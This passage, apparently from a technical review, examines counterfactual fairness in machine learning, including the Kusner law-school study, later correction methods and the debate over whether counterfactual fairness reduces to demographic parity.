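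Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) address this ambiguity in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*. They assume that, within each group, a feature always rises or always falls with a single background variable. For one numerical feature, they prove that changing people's group must then either preserve their ranks or reverse them. Their system trains ten generators of counterfactual features and penalises the predictor for the largest gap any of them produces.

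Ma and colleagues criticise FairLearning as impractical because it requires the true causal model. Their own method requires users to specify less, but users must still sort the features into those A affects and those it doesn't. Its guarantee also requires that no hidden factor influences both A and the affected features once the other features are taken into account, and that every group includes people with each combination of values of those other features.

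### Correcting a finished predictor

Zhou and colleagues show that a designer who has the right counterfactuals can make a predictor counterfactually fair without a penalty. The designer applies an ordinary predictor to a person's real and counterfactual features, then averages the two results, weighting each by its group's share of the population. If U is independent of A and can be determined from A and X together, averaging the best unconstrained predictor in this way gives the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor.

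In the policing example from the last section, the best unfair predictor gives 4U for one group and 4U + 2 for the other. With groups of equal size, the average is 4U + 1, the fair predictor found earlier. Zhou and colleagues' formula for the unavoidable loss of accuracy is the variance of A times the average squared effect of A on Y at a fixed U. Here it gives 1/4 × 2² = 1, which matches the mean squared error in the earlier table. Zhou and colleagues also show that if the error in the counterfactual features is at most ε, and the predictor changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, the average gap is at most Lε.

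*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) gives another way to correct a finished predictor, using the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The method first infers a student's ability V from her features and group. It then ranks her prediction among those for members of her group with similar ability, and replaces it with the average of the groups' predictions at that rank and ability level. If two groups are equal in size and the 70th-percentile prediction at her ability level is 2.8 in one and 3.2 in the other, students at that rank in both groups receive 3.0.

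This keeps useful information in the features that a predictor based on V alone would discard. It requires no retraining, but the school must know each applicant's group and have a formula that recovers V, and V must be independent of the group. Unlike FairLearning's counterfactual, this one holds only ability fixed and redraws chance influences, such as a noisy neighbour during homework. The bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of records, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many records.

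De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, use optimal transport earlier in the process, to create the counterfactual features. They match people in one group to people in the other so that the total squared change in features is as small as possible. For X = A + U, this moves everyone by one point, just as the causal model does. They prove that the two approaches agree for some models, including linear ones with additive errors. If ranks actually reverse between groups, the match with the smallest total change gives the wrong counterfactuals.

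### Doing without the user's causal graph

*FairPFN* (2025) moves the causal assumptions into pre-training. Its developers generated about 1.5 million random causal models, each with a binary protected attribute that nothing else in the model causes. From each model, they produced a table of biased data, then removed every arrow out of the protected attribute and produced a second set of outcomes. They trained a transformer neural network to predict the second set of outcomes from the biased table. A user supplies a new table and marks the protected column, and the network returns predictions without further training or a causal graph.

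In 40% of tests on 600 synthetic datasets, no competing method beat FairPFN on both fairness and accuracy, although some competitors had access to the true causal quantities. FairPFN's errors varied most on datasets with fewer than 250 records. When another variable in the causal model caused the protected attribute, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier. It also doesn't remove the influence of a second protected attribute.

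The user no longer chooses a causal model, but the predictions still depend on the causal models the developers generated. The two equations above, one with the sign of U reversed, produce identical data, so FairPFN would make identical predictions for both even though they imply different counterfactuals. Training on fair outcomes also matters. Liu and Khalil (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested TabPFN, a related network also trained on synthetic causal models, but to predict ordinary outcomes, and found only moderate and inconsistent improvements in fairness.

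A language model can also write the counterfactual record. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) give an eight-billion-parameter model a person's data and ask what the record would have been with a different protected attribute. They instruct the model to change only features with a plausible causal link to the attribute and to avoid stereotypes. They then locate the layers of a separate prediction network through which the attribute affects the output, and adjust the network's internal values there. They say the method needs no prior causal model, but acknowledge that its success depends on the causal model assumed in generating the counterfactuals. That causal model is now what the language model learned from its training text, which is harder to inspect than written equations.

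A designer who knows only part of the causal structure can instead use a weaker requirement. The method in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) needs only a graph of how clusters of variables affect one another. It enforces interventional fairness, which compares predictions across a population after setting A to different values. The earlier hidden-coin rule would satisfy this requirement.

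## What did the law-school study do, and what did it find?

Kusner and colleagues applied their method to the records of more than 20,000 American law students. They built two fair predictors of first-year grades, Fair K and Fair Add, and compared them with two ordinary ones, Full and Unaware. Full uses every feature, including race and sex, while Unaware uses only LSAT and GPA.

### The students and their grades

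The records come from a survey by the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT. In the late 1980s, there were rumours that very few minority law graduates passed the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, and nobody had national figures to confirm or refute them. LSAC therefore followed students who started law school in autumn 1991 through graduation and up to five sittings of the exam. Wightman (1998), in *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study*, reports that 163 of the 172 invited schools took part. About 40,000 students entered law school that year, and 27,478 of them filled in a questionnaire and agreed to release their grades and exam results.

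Kusner and colleagues used a version of the data with 21,790 students. The file gives each student's race, sex, LSAT score, college GPA and first-year law grades. The eight racial labels are white, black, Asian, Mexican, Puerto Rican, Hispanic, American Indian and other. About 56% of the students are men. The LSAT used a different scale then, so scores run from 11 to 48, with an average of about 37.

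Other researchers use different versions of the same survey. *A Forked River Runs Through Law* (2014), a study of gaps in law-school outcomes, describes the full set of 27,478 students, of whom 6,758 also received three follow-up surveys. *law.school.admissions*, a dataset for the statistical language R, has 20,800 students and includes family income, which the 2017 study doesn't use. It records first-year results as a student's decile within the school. Two papers based on "the law-school data" may therefore cover different students and use different measures of success.

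In the 2017 version, the first-year average is a standardised score. Law schools grade on different scales, so Wightman standardised final cumulative grades within each school to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She describes doing this only for cumulative grades. But the first-year column is labelled ZFYA, where Z usually marks a standardised score, and it has a mean of 0.10 and a spread close to 1, so LSAC probably treated both kinds of grade in the same way. The mean may be slightly above 0 because some weaker students are missing from the file.

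If first-year average (FYA) is standardized within each school, an FYA of 0 means an average first year at the student's own school, however selective that school is. Wightman noted this drawback and made a further adjustment for differences between schools in her own analysis. Standardizing within schools probably also makes FYA harder to predict, because students with high LSAT scores tend to go to schools where their classmates have high scores too, and FYA compares them only with those classmates.

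### Level 2: inferring a student's knowledge

Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affect both LSAT and GPA, so a Level 1 predictor had no inputs left and could only predict the same grade for every applicant.

For Level 2, they assumed that each student has an unobserved amount of knowledge, K, which affects all three scores and does not depend on race or sex. With R for race and S for sex, the model is

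K ~ Normal(0, 1)

GPA ~ Normal(b_G + w_GK·K + w_GR·R + w_GS·S, σ_G)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b_L + w_LK·K + w_LR·R + w_LS·S))

FYA ~ Normal(w_FK·K + w_FR·R + w_FS·S, 1).

The sign ~ means "has the distribution". Each w is a weight estimated from the data. Its first subscript letter stands for the score and its second for the cause, so w_GK is the effect of knowledge on GPA. The b terms are baselines. The last number in each normal distribution is its standard deviation, which measures random scatter.

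The Poisson distribution describes whole-number counts, which suits LSAT scores. The function exp keeps the average positive and makes each effect multiply it. For example, if belonging to a group lowered the sum in brackets by 0.25, it would multiply the expected score by exp(−0.25), or about 0.78, reducing an expected score of 37 to about 29.

Kusner and colleagues estimated K with Stan, a programming language for fitting probability models by sampling. The Fair K model then predicts FYA from a student's estimated K alone.

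Two assumptions in these equations fit the data poorly. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so an expected LSAT score of 37 has a standard deviation of about 6.1. But the middle half of the actual scores lies between 33 and 41, which implies a standard deviation of 5.9 for a bell-shaped distribution. The equation therefore attributes to chance at least as much variation as the scores contain in total, even before adding the effects of knowledge, race and sex. The FYA equation has the same problem, because it fixes the random scatter at 1, slightly more than the actual grades vary. Overstating the noise in LSAT scores gives them too little weight as evidence of K, which may have made Fair K less accurate.

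### Level 3: one applicant, step by step

The Level 3 model replaces knowledge with an error term for each score:

GPA = b_G + w_GR·R + w_GS·S + e_G

LSAT = b_L + w_LR·R + w_LS·S + e_L

FYA = b_F + w_FR·R + w_FS·S + e_F.

The model assumes that the error terms are independent of race and sex, but the terms may be correlated with one another. A student whose GPA is higher than race and sex would predict will often have a higher LSAT score than predicted too.

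Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 1 for black applicants and 0 for white ones, that S is 1 for women and 0 for men, and that the first two regressions give

GPA = 3.2 − 0.3R + 0.1S + e_G

LSAT = 38 − 7R − S + e_L.

A second regression, which predicts past students' FYA from their error terms, gives

Ŷ = 0.1 + 0.4e_G + 0.05e_L.

A black woman applies with a GPA of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 34.

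1. The equations predict a GPA of 3.0 and an LSAT score of 30 for black women. Her error terms are therefore 0.3 and 4.
2. Her predicted FYA is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.42.
3. To check for fairness, set R to 0 and keep the error terms. Her GPA becomes 3.6 and her LSAT score 41. The equations predict 3.3 and 37 for white women, so subtracting gives 0.3 and 4 again, and the prediction is still 0.42.

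A formula that put the same weights on the raw scores would have given her a prediction 0.47 higher if she had been white, with 0.12 coming from the extra 0.3 of GPA and 0.35 from the extra 7 LSAT points. If the causal model is right, Unaware is unfair in this way because it uses the raw scores.

For a white woman whose real scores are 3.3 and 34, the error terms would be 0 and −3, and Fair Add would predict an FYA of −0.05. The 0.47 difference between the two women's predictions comes entirely from the assumption that race caused the average differences in scores. If something else caused part of those differences, Fair Add removes that part too.

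### How accurate were the predictors?

Kusner and colleagues trained each predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the other 20%, about 4,360 people. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual FYA. A replication in the code repository *Fair Machine Learning Using Causal Inference* produced nearly the same errors.

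| Predictor | Inputs to the final regression | RMSE, 2017 | RMSE, replication | Share of variance predicted (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race, sex | 0.873 | 0.873 | 18% |
| Unaware | LSAT, GPA | 0.894 | 0.896 | 14% |
| Fair Add | error terms of LSAT and GPA | 0.918 | 0.918 | 9% |
| Fair K | estimated knowledge | 0.929 | 0.936 | 7% |

The last column compares each predictor with one that gives every student the average grade. That predictor's RMSE equals the standard deviation of FYA. The middle half of the grades lies between −0.55 and 0.75, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.964 if the grades follow a bell curve. The share of variance each predictor explains is then 1 − RMSE²/0.964².

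These percentages are sensitive to the standard deviation. They would be 14% for Full and 5% for Fair Add if it were 0.94, and 24% and 16% if it were 1.

Fair Add loses about half of the variation in first-year grades that Full can predict, and Fair K loses about 60%. Kusner and colleagues describe the loss as "a small amount of accuracy", and the RMSE does rise by only 5 or 6% from Full to the fair predictors, but LSAT and GPA predict little of the variation in grades to begin with.

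Some of that loss is intended, because Full also predicts any effects of race and sex on recorded FYA. There is no record of the grades the students would have earned in a fair world, so the study can't show which predictor would come closest to them.

Fair Add predicts more accurately than Fair K, as Kusner and colleagues expected from its stronger assumptions. They report results from a single split of the data, without margins of error, but the replication found the same order and a slightly larger gap. Only its Fair K result differs noticeably from the original. Fair K's input has to be estimated by sampling, which took the replicators more than 45 hours.

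The paper describes all four predictors as logistic regressions, which must be a mistake, or at least a loose use of the term. Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, so its output lies between 0 and 1. FYA is a continuous grade that can be negative, and graphs on a conference poster by Kusner and colleagues show predicted grades as low as about −1. The errors also look like those of ordinary linear regression. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* fitted a linear regression to the same kind of data and got an RMSE of 0.871, against 0.873 for Full.

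### The fairness test

Kusner and colleagues then tested whether Full and Unaware were counterfactually fair. They assumed the Level 2 model was true and estimated its weights from the real data. They then used it to generate artificial scores, first with the students' real race and sex and then with a different race or sex. They trained the predictors on both sets of scores and plotted the two distributions of predicted FYA. For a fair predictor, the two curves should lie on top of each other.

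The poster shows four swaps: black and white, Asian and white, Mexican and white, and female and male. Full's curves moved apart for all three racial swaps but hardly at all for sex. Unaware showed the same pattern with smaller shifts. Swapping race affects Unaware's predictions only through the test score and college grades, while Full also uses race as an input.

Kusner and colleagues traced the result for sex to the fitted weights. The weights on GPA were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and those on LSAT were 1.1 for both. In this model, changing a person's sex changes their expected scores only by the difference between the weights, which is 0.13 for GPA and zero for LSAT.

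If the model used GPA on its usual scale, a change of 0.13 is about a third of a standard deviation, which is not negligible. It has little effect on predicted FYA because GPA is a weak predictor. With the invented weight of 0.4 from the example above, it would change a prediction by 0.05. This is enough to explain the result for the Unaware model. The Full model also takes sex as an input, so its result also requires the coefficient on sex to be small or to roughly cancel the change from GPA.

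The graphs are a weaker test of fairness than Definition 5, which compares each person's prediction with the one they would have received in another group. The curves pool everyone's predictions, so they could still coincide if half the students gained from a change of group and the other half lost by the same amount. Curves that move apart show unfairness if the predictor stays the same. But Kusner and colleagues retrained it on the counterfactual scores, so some of the gap may come from changes in its coefficients.

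Kusner et al. did not run the test on their own two predictors, Fair K and Fair Add. Fair K would pass if it could use K itself, since K does not descend from race or sex in the Level 2 model. Fair Add would fail slightly, because it assumes that race adds or subtracts points, whereas in the Level 2 model race multiplies the expected LSAT score. For example, a student whose expected score is 10% above her group's average is 3.7 points above it if the average is 37, but only 3 points if it is 30. Her LSAT error term therefore changes with her race. With the invented weight of 0.05, her predicted FYA would change by 0.035, far less than the 0.47 for raw scores.

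### Testing a method inside its own model

Kusner and colleagues anticipated the objection that their method would "obviously" do better in a world where their assumptions hold, and they called it unwarranted. Researchers in causal inference usually test methods on simulated data from a model that the method covers, mainly to see how competing methods behave with limited data. In their view, checking the causal model is a separate task with its own extensive literature. They left the question of how well the method works when its assumptions are wrong to later work.

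This is a good defence of simulation in general, but it doesn't fit the law-school test very well. The test takes two predictors that use LSAT and GPA, and confirms that changing race alters their output in a model where race alters LSAT and GPA. The theory already implied this result, and the real data determine only the size of the weights. The test does not compare how several fair methods perform on small samples.

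Those weights can't establish the causal claim either. The model assumes that K has the same distribution in every racial group, so it attributes any difference in average scores between groups to race, whatever produced it. The study shows that the method can be applied to real records and how much it reduces accuracy. It can't show that a real applicant would have received the same prediction from Fair K had she belonged to another group.

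### Later results on the same survey

Researchers have since used the LSAC data as a standard test for new methods. The prediction errors they report are hard to compare directly because the studies group students differently and start from different ordinary predictors. The table therefore shows each fair predictor's RMSE divided by that of the ordinary predictor in the same study.

| Study | Racial groups | Fair predictor | RMSE relative to the ordinary predictor |
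|---|---|---|---|
| Kusner and colleagues | as labelled in the file | Fair K | 1.064 |
| Kusner and colleagues | as labelled in the file | Fair Add | 1.052 |
| *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* | white, non-white | background variables only | 1.046 |
| *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* | white, non-white | weighted average of real and counterfactual predictions | 1.045 |
| *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* | black, white | Fair K | 1.086 |
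| *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* | black, white | optimal transport | 1.054 |

Making the predictions fair raises RMSE by 4 to 9% in every case. The newer methods are not clearly better than Fair Add, which needs only a few linear regressions, but the methods were tested on different samples and groups, so they can't be ranked firmly.

The conformal study measured the kind of shift that the 2017 paper showed only in graphs. It used data on 21,791 students and treated all non-white students as one group. Its causal model came from LiNGAM, an algorithm that infers the direction of cause and effect from patterns in linear data. The model was restricted so that nothing could cause race or sex, and FYA could not cause any other variable. Under this model, switching a student from one racial group to the other changed the prediction of an ordinary linear regression by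 0.72 on average, about three quarters of the standard deviation of FYA.

The study mainly concerns prediction intervals, which should contain a student's actual first-year average (FYA) 90% of the time. Conformal prediction finds such an interval by checking how far predictions missed for a separate set of past students and choosing a margin that would have covered 90% of them. To make the interval fair, the new method measures how far a possible grade lies from the student's real prediction and from her counterfactual one. It combines the two distances symmetrically, for instance by averaging them, so she gets the same interval in either group. The underlying prediction does not change, so it remains unfair.

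The ordinary intervals were 2.85 wide on average, and a student's real and counterfactual intervals did not overlap on about 40% of their combined range. The new method removed this difference, but its intervals were 3.11 wide. If grades followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.964, 90% of them would fall within a range of about 3.17. A school could therefore give every applicant that same interval around the average grade, which would be perfectly fair and only slightly wider than the new method's intervals.

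Intervals built around fair predictors were narrower, at 2.96 to 2.97, probably because of where they are centred. With two groups and a linear model, the new method centres its interval halfway between a student's two predictions. The averaging method of Zhou and colleagues weights the predictions by group size instead. Most students in the survey are white, so the weighted centre lies closer to most of the actual grades, and a narrower interval is enough.

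*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* restricts the data to black and white students and leaves out sex. Its ordinary predictor is a regression that includes squared terms. The paper measures unfairness by how far the two groups' predictions differ among students with the same inferred ability. With ability inferred by the 2017 Level 2 method, optimal transport cut unfairness to 0.9% of its original level, and Fair K cut it to 0.15% but had a larger error. A competing method that equalises the groups' predictions without considering ability left 8.8% of the original unfairness.

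The results were much less convincing when a variational autoencoder inferred ability. Optimal transport then raised the RMSE by only 0.2%, but it left 20% of the original unfairness. The study presents this as evidence that the method remains stable, but the results for Fair K suggest a problem with the inferred ability. Fair K uses ability alone, so its predictions would have the same distribution in both groups if ability were independent of race. Instead, the squared distance between the groups' distributions was still 69% of the ordinary predictor's. The inferred ability must therefore contain information about race, which violates an assumption of the method and means that comparing students with equal inferred ability no longer shows whether the predictions are fair.

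## Is it demographic parity under another name?

Demographic parity is much easier to check than counterfactual fairness because a school needs only its predictions and each applicant's group, not a causal model. If the two requirements were equivalent, the causal model would be unnecessary. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) came close to claiming that they are equivalent in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, which AAAI, a large AI conference, published in 2023. Silva wrote his 2024 note mainly as a reply to that paper.

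### What the 2017 supplement conceded

Kusner and colleagues had discussed the connection to demographic parity themselves. Suppose X = αA + e, with e independent of A. A and X together determine e, and a predictor that uses only e has the same distribution in every group, because e does. In Lemma 2, they generalise this to any case where A and X determine all the background variables the predictor uses, and any recorded features it uses are independent of A given those variables. The lemma also needs the background variables to be independent of A, which the surrounding text assumes but the statement leaves out.

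The fair predictor in the red-car example, 3U, meets these conditions. Aggression has the same distribution in both racial groups, so the predicted accident rates do too.

Parity can fail when A and X leave U uncertain. In the earlier example where the school learns only whether X = A + U reaches 2, FairLearning assigns an average of 0.5 to the half of applicants with A = 0 who fail and 2.5 to the half who pass. With A = 1, it assigns 0 to the quarter who fail and 2 to the three quarters who pass. The mean prediction is 1.5 in both groups, but a school that admitted everyone above 2.2 would take half of the first group and nobody from the second. As explained earlier, these averages aren't exactly counterfactually fair either.

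### From counterfactual fairness to parity

Rosenblatt and Witter's Theorem 5 covers any counterfactually fair predictor, provided that U is independent of A. The proof is short.

1. Definition 5 holds for every set of features x. Averaging over everyone in group a gives P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a), because setting A to the value it already has changes nothing.
2. Once A is set to a′, the prediction depends only on U. Since U has the same distribution in both groups, P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | A = a′), and the right-hand side is simply P(Ŷ = y | A = a′).
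3. The two equations have the same left-hand side, so P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′), which is demographic parity.

Fawkes and colleagues had proved the same implication a few months earlier, as Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge.

Silva accepts this proof for the simplest causal structure, in which A and an independent U cause X and the predictor uses U. He objects that Rosenblatt and Witter treat this special case as the whole of counterfactual fairness. In the earlier example, where only the applicant's own race is protected, a predictor that uses her mother's race is counterfactually fair, but its predictions will differ between groups because an applicant's race and her mother's are strongly correlated.

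Rosenblatt and Witter defend the independence of U and A partly on moral grounds. They describe latent variables as things within a person's control, and argue that if these depended on race, so would people's inherent "worthiness". But background variables in a causal model are whatever the recorded variables don't cause, and they can include family wealth or the quality of local schools. These can differ between racial groups because of history, without any difference in people's worth.

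Path-specific fairness, which allows a protected attribute to influence a decision through some routes, doesn't imply parity either. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than of men, largely because women applied to more competitive courses. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in this example, counterfactual fairness implies parity if sex shares no hidden causes with the other variables. Under that assumption, the unequal overall admission rates rule out counterfactual fairness in its basic form. Path-specific fairness permits those rates if the university regards choice of course as a legitimate influence and sex has no other effect on admission.

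Where the proof's assumption holds, a school can test a predictor by comparing its predictions for each group. A clear difference means the predictor isn't counterfactually fair. The test is useful because the school can't observe what an applicant would have scored in another group.

### From parity to counterfactual fairness

The converse, Theorem 4, "modifies" any predictor Ŷ′ that satisfies parity. It treats the output, u = Ŷ′(X, A), as the person's latent variable, and the new predictor returns u unchanged. Parity makes u independent of A. Changing A while holding u fixed doesn't change the prediction, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

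A rule can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. Take X = A + U again, with U equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and suppose the school sees the exact score. Applicants with A = 0 score from 0 to 3, and applicants with A = 1 score from 1 to 4. A perverse school that admits everyone who scores 0 or 4 takes a quarter of each group, so it satisfies parity. But a rejected applicant with A = 0 and a score of 3 would have scored 4 in the other group and been admitted, and an admitted applicant with a score of 0 would have scored 1 and been rejected. The decisions also reverse for applicants with A = 1 and the same values of U, so half of all applicants would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

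Theorem 4 turns this rule into a fair one by naming the decision "u" and treating it as a fact about the applicant that her group doesn't affect, even though it does in the model that produced the scores. Silva calls this mistake reification, which here means treating a computed number as a real cause. He points out that the 2017 paper asked designers to postulate latent variables from "explicit domain knowledge", not from a predictor they already had.

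Rosenblatt and Witter knew that their result depends on choosing the causal model afterwards. They cite a theorem by Nilforoshan and colleagues showing that a parity predictor needn't be counterfactually fair when the causal model is given in advance, and they say that their own setting lets them build the model themselves. Their result is correct given that freedom, but it doesn't support their paper's title, because counterfactual fairness is meant to be judged in a model that somebody believes.

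The stronger claim has persisted despite the reply. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites the two theorems, concludes that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent, and rejects counterfactual fairness partly for that reason.

### The same data with different counterfactuals

Silva also gives a counterexample in which the protected attribute shares no unmeasured cause with any other variable, as in a randomised trial. A person would score X₀ in group 0 and X₁ in group 1. Both scores follow a standard normal distribution, with correlation ρ. Observed scores then have the same distribution in both groups, so a predictor that repeats the observed score, Ŷ = X, satisfies demographic parity.

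Suppose a student in group 0 scores x. Under the usual formula for two correlated normal variables, her score in group 1 would have been normally distributed with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². (Silva's text sets both means to 1, but this formula needs means of 0.) The possibilities for a student who scores 2, which puts her in the top 2 or 3% of her group, are as follows.

| ρ | Mean of her score in the other group | Standard deviation | Chance of scoring 2 or more there |
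|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 12% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2% |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0% |

If ρ = 1, every student would have scored the same in either group, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0, a student's actual score carries no information about the score she would have had in the other group. The student at the top of one group would probably have been somewhere in the middle of the other, and the predictor is counterfactually unfair to almost everyone.

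No data can reveal ρ. A school sees X₀ for students in group 0 and X₁ for students in group 1, but never both scores for the same student, so every value of ρ produces the same records. A randomised trial wouldn't help, because it also puts each person in only one group.

Fawkes and Evans measured how little parity guarantees when the prediction is yes or no. If 60% of each group receives a favourable prediction, then at one extreme the same 60% of people would receive it in either group. At the other, 40% would receive it only in group 0, another 40% only in group 1, and 20% in both. The share of people whose prediction doesn't depend on their group can therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%. If half of each group receives a favourable prediction, that share can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Fawkes and Evans proved that in general no set of statistical independences puts a lower limit on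 it.

Demographic parity leads to counterfactual fairness under stronger causal assumptions. In the red-car model, X = 2A + U, so belonging to the second group adds exactly 2 to everyone's liking for red cars. Suppose an insurer knows nothing about causes and looks for a formula pX + qA + c whose predictions have the same distribution in both groups. Substituting for X gives pU + (2p + q)A + c, and parity requires q = −2p. The formula then reduces to pU + c, which is counterfactually fair. Silva comments that in cases like this the causal assumption is hidden in the equation, which gives each driver the same U in either group. If each driver had a separate U for each group, the insurer would find the same formula, but it could be counterfactually unfair.

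### The law-school data again

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six predictors on the law-school records, using four groups defined by two racial categories and two sexes. Three predictors were their versions of the 2017 paper's Levels 1, 2 and 3, and one was a full linear model with race and sex as inputs. The other two were simple rules that adjust the full model's predictions to make the groups match.

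The first rule rescales. It works out how many standard deviations a student's prediction lies above her own group's mean, then gives her the value that lies equally far above the overall mean. If her group's predictions have a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a prediction of 0.2 is two standard deviations up. With an overall mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, she receives 0.9. The second rule does the same with percentiles, so a student at the 70th percentile of her group receives the 70th-percentile prediction of the whole population. (The published pseudocode has the two steps of this rule inverted. Silva gives the correct formula.)

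To check parity, they used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all students together and compares the groups' average ranks. Its statistic, H, is the share of the variation in ranks that lies between groups, multiplied by one less than the number of students. If four groups are drawn from the same distribution, H averages about 3 and exceeds 7.8 about 5% of the time.

| Predictor | RMSE | H for its predictions |
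|---|---|---|
| Full linear model | 0.881 | 829 |
| "Level 1" (LSAT and GPA only) | 0.933 | 221 |
| Level 2 (inferred knowledge) | 0.936 | 0.346 |
| Level 3 (residuals) | 0.908 | 69.3 |
| Rescaling rule | 0.919 | 0.165 |
| Percentile rule | 0.921 | 0.035 |

Rosenblatt and Witter concluded that the two simple rules beat all three existing algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed. The table supports this for Level 2, which also took far more computation, but not for Level 3, which had lower error than every predictor except the full model. Rosenblatt and Witter report the same findings on a set of loan applications and on simulated health-care data.

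Rosenblatt and Witter's "Level 1" is mislabeled. The real Level 1 had no usable features in this survey, so they substituted fairness through unawareness. Silva found this puzzling because the two approaches are almost complete opposites.

#### Why the residuals still differ

Level 3 regresses out race and sex, but the LSAT residuals still differed between the four groups (H = 84.6), and the GPA residuals differed a little (H = 10.8). The knowledge inferred at Level 2 didn't differ between the groups (H = 0.347).

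A regression on race and sex removes differences between averages, and it leaves three other kinds of difference in place.

- It adds one number for race and another for sex. If black women's average LSAT score isn't the sum of the two effects, part of the gap stays in the residuals.
- Two groups can have the same mean but different shapes. Suppose one group's residuals are −3, 1, 1 and 1 and another's are 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both average zero, but a random member of the first group beats a random member of the second 9 times out of 16.
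- Two groups can have different spreads. The group with the wider spread will then supply more of the very high predictions. The Kruskal-Wallis test largely misses this kind of difference, so a low H doesn't establish parity.

Rosenblatt and Witter also read too much into their p-values. They take p = 0.951 for Level 2 to mean that the groups very probably match, but a p-value isn't the probability that a hypothesis is true. A value this high means only that the test found no evidence of a difference.

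They describe Level 3 as an algorithm that "ostensibly satisfies counterfactual fairness" without achieving demographic parity. Silva replies that this confuses the definition with using a wrong model. A predictor built from residuals is counterfactually fair if race and sex only add a fixed amount to each score. If they don't, its failure is not evidence about the definition.

He is right about the definition, but his defence is awkward for the 2017 study because Fair Add rests on the same additive equations, applied to the same survey. According to the supplement, the independence of the errors "can be falsified". Rosenblatt and Witter's fit of the LSAT equation gave a value of 84.6, which falsifies independence for that equation. But the failure is partial. If all the tests used the same students, the share of variation in ranks that lay between groups was 92% lower for Level 3's predictions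 than for the full model's.

#### Rankings within a group

Rosenblatt and Witter then took 40 black men from the data and compared how the six predictors ranked them. The full model and the two simple rules gave the same ranking, because both rules keep the order within each group. The three Levels ranked the men very differently from the full model and from one another.

They propose a new criterion in response, called preserving group ordering. An algorithm meets it if, within each group, it keeps people in the order that the original "unfair" labels gave them. They argue that a student who does better than another under the same unfair conditions should also do better once those conditions are gone, and that people won't trust a system that reorders them for no visible reason.

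They also offer a proof that preserving people's order can conflict with counterfactual fairness. Exactly one of two men, Teal and Lucas, is charming, and a coin flip decides which. The predictor forecasts success for short people who are charming and tall people who are charmless. Each man has an even chance of a favourable prediction at either height, so the distribution of predictions stays the same, but changing both men's height reverses their order. Silva objects that the example ties two people's traits together, which the definition does not cover. The predictor is also another version of the earlier hidden-coin rule, so it would fail the stricter definition of counterfactual fairness.

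Silva thinks we should expect the scrambled rankings. The predictors use different information, and LSAT and GPA predict first-year grades only weakly, so small changes in the inputs change people's ranks a lot. To illustrate this, he applied the percentile rule twice to samples of 40 black students, once to the full model's predictions and once to their actual grades. The two "fair" rankings agreed poorly. He asks why a fair predictor should keep an unfair one's order when that order matches the students' actual grades so poorly.

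This explains Level 2, but it can't explain Level 3. By a standard least-squares result, a regression on LSAT, GPA, race and sex gives the two scores exactly the same weights as a regression on their residuals. Among people of the same race and sex, the two predictions therefore differ only by a constant and must rank everyone identically. Rosenblatt and Witter fitted their regressions with Adam, an iterative optimiser that can stop short of the exact solution, so incomplete fitting may explain the disagreement. It would also explain why their "Level 1" did worse than Level 3, when the 2017 study found the reverse.

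The same algebra shows that subtracting a group's mean from the full model's predictions leaves almost exactly the part that Level 3 uses. The rescaling rule then stretches this part to match the spread of the whole population's predictions. That spread is too wide because it includes the differences between groups, and this probably explains the rule's slightly higher error. With linear models and these two scores, a school would end up with nearly the same predictor whether it wanted parity or Level 3 counterfactual fairness.

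### When a different group criterion fits

Parity is the right statistical check only for some kinds of data. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out which criterion fits which situation. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only the part of the features that A doesn't affect, so the right criterion depends on how that part comes to be associated with A in the data.

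In the first situation, measurement error, race affects whose crimes the police record but not who commits them. The features that race doesn't affect are then statistically independent of race, so a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity.

The second is selection on the outcome. For example, a dataset may contain only people who had laboratory tests, which sick people and richer people are more likely to have. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups of 100 have the disease, and a fair predictor is right for 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy. It flags 50 people in each group. But if the dataset omits half of the healthy people in the second group, it contains 75 people from that group, and the predictor flags 45 of them, or 60%. Demographic parity fails only because those healthy people are missing. The predictor still flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the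 healthy in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds, which requires both rates to be equal across groups. Equalized odds extends equality of opportunity to people with the unfavourable outcome.

The third is selection on the features, as when a bank has repayment records only for customers whose finances and group led them to borrow from it. The matching criterion is calibration, introduced earlier as predictive parity.

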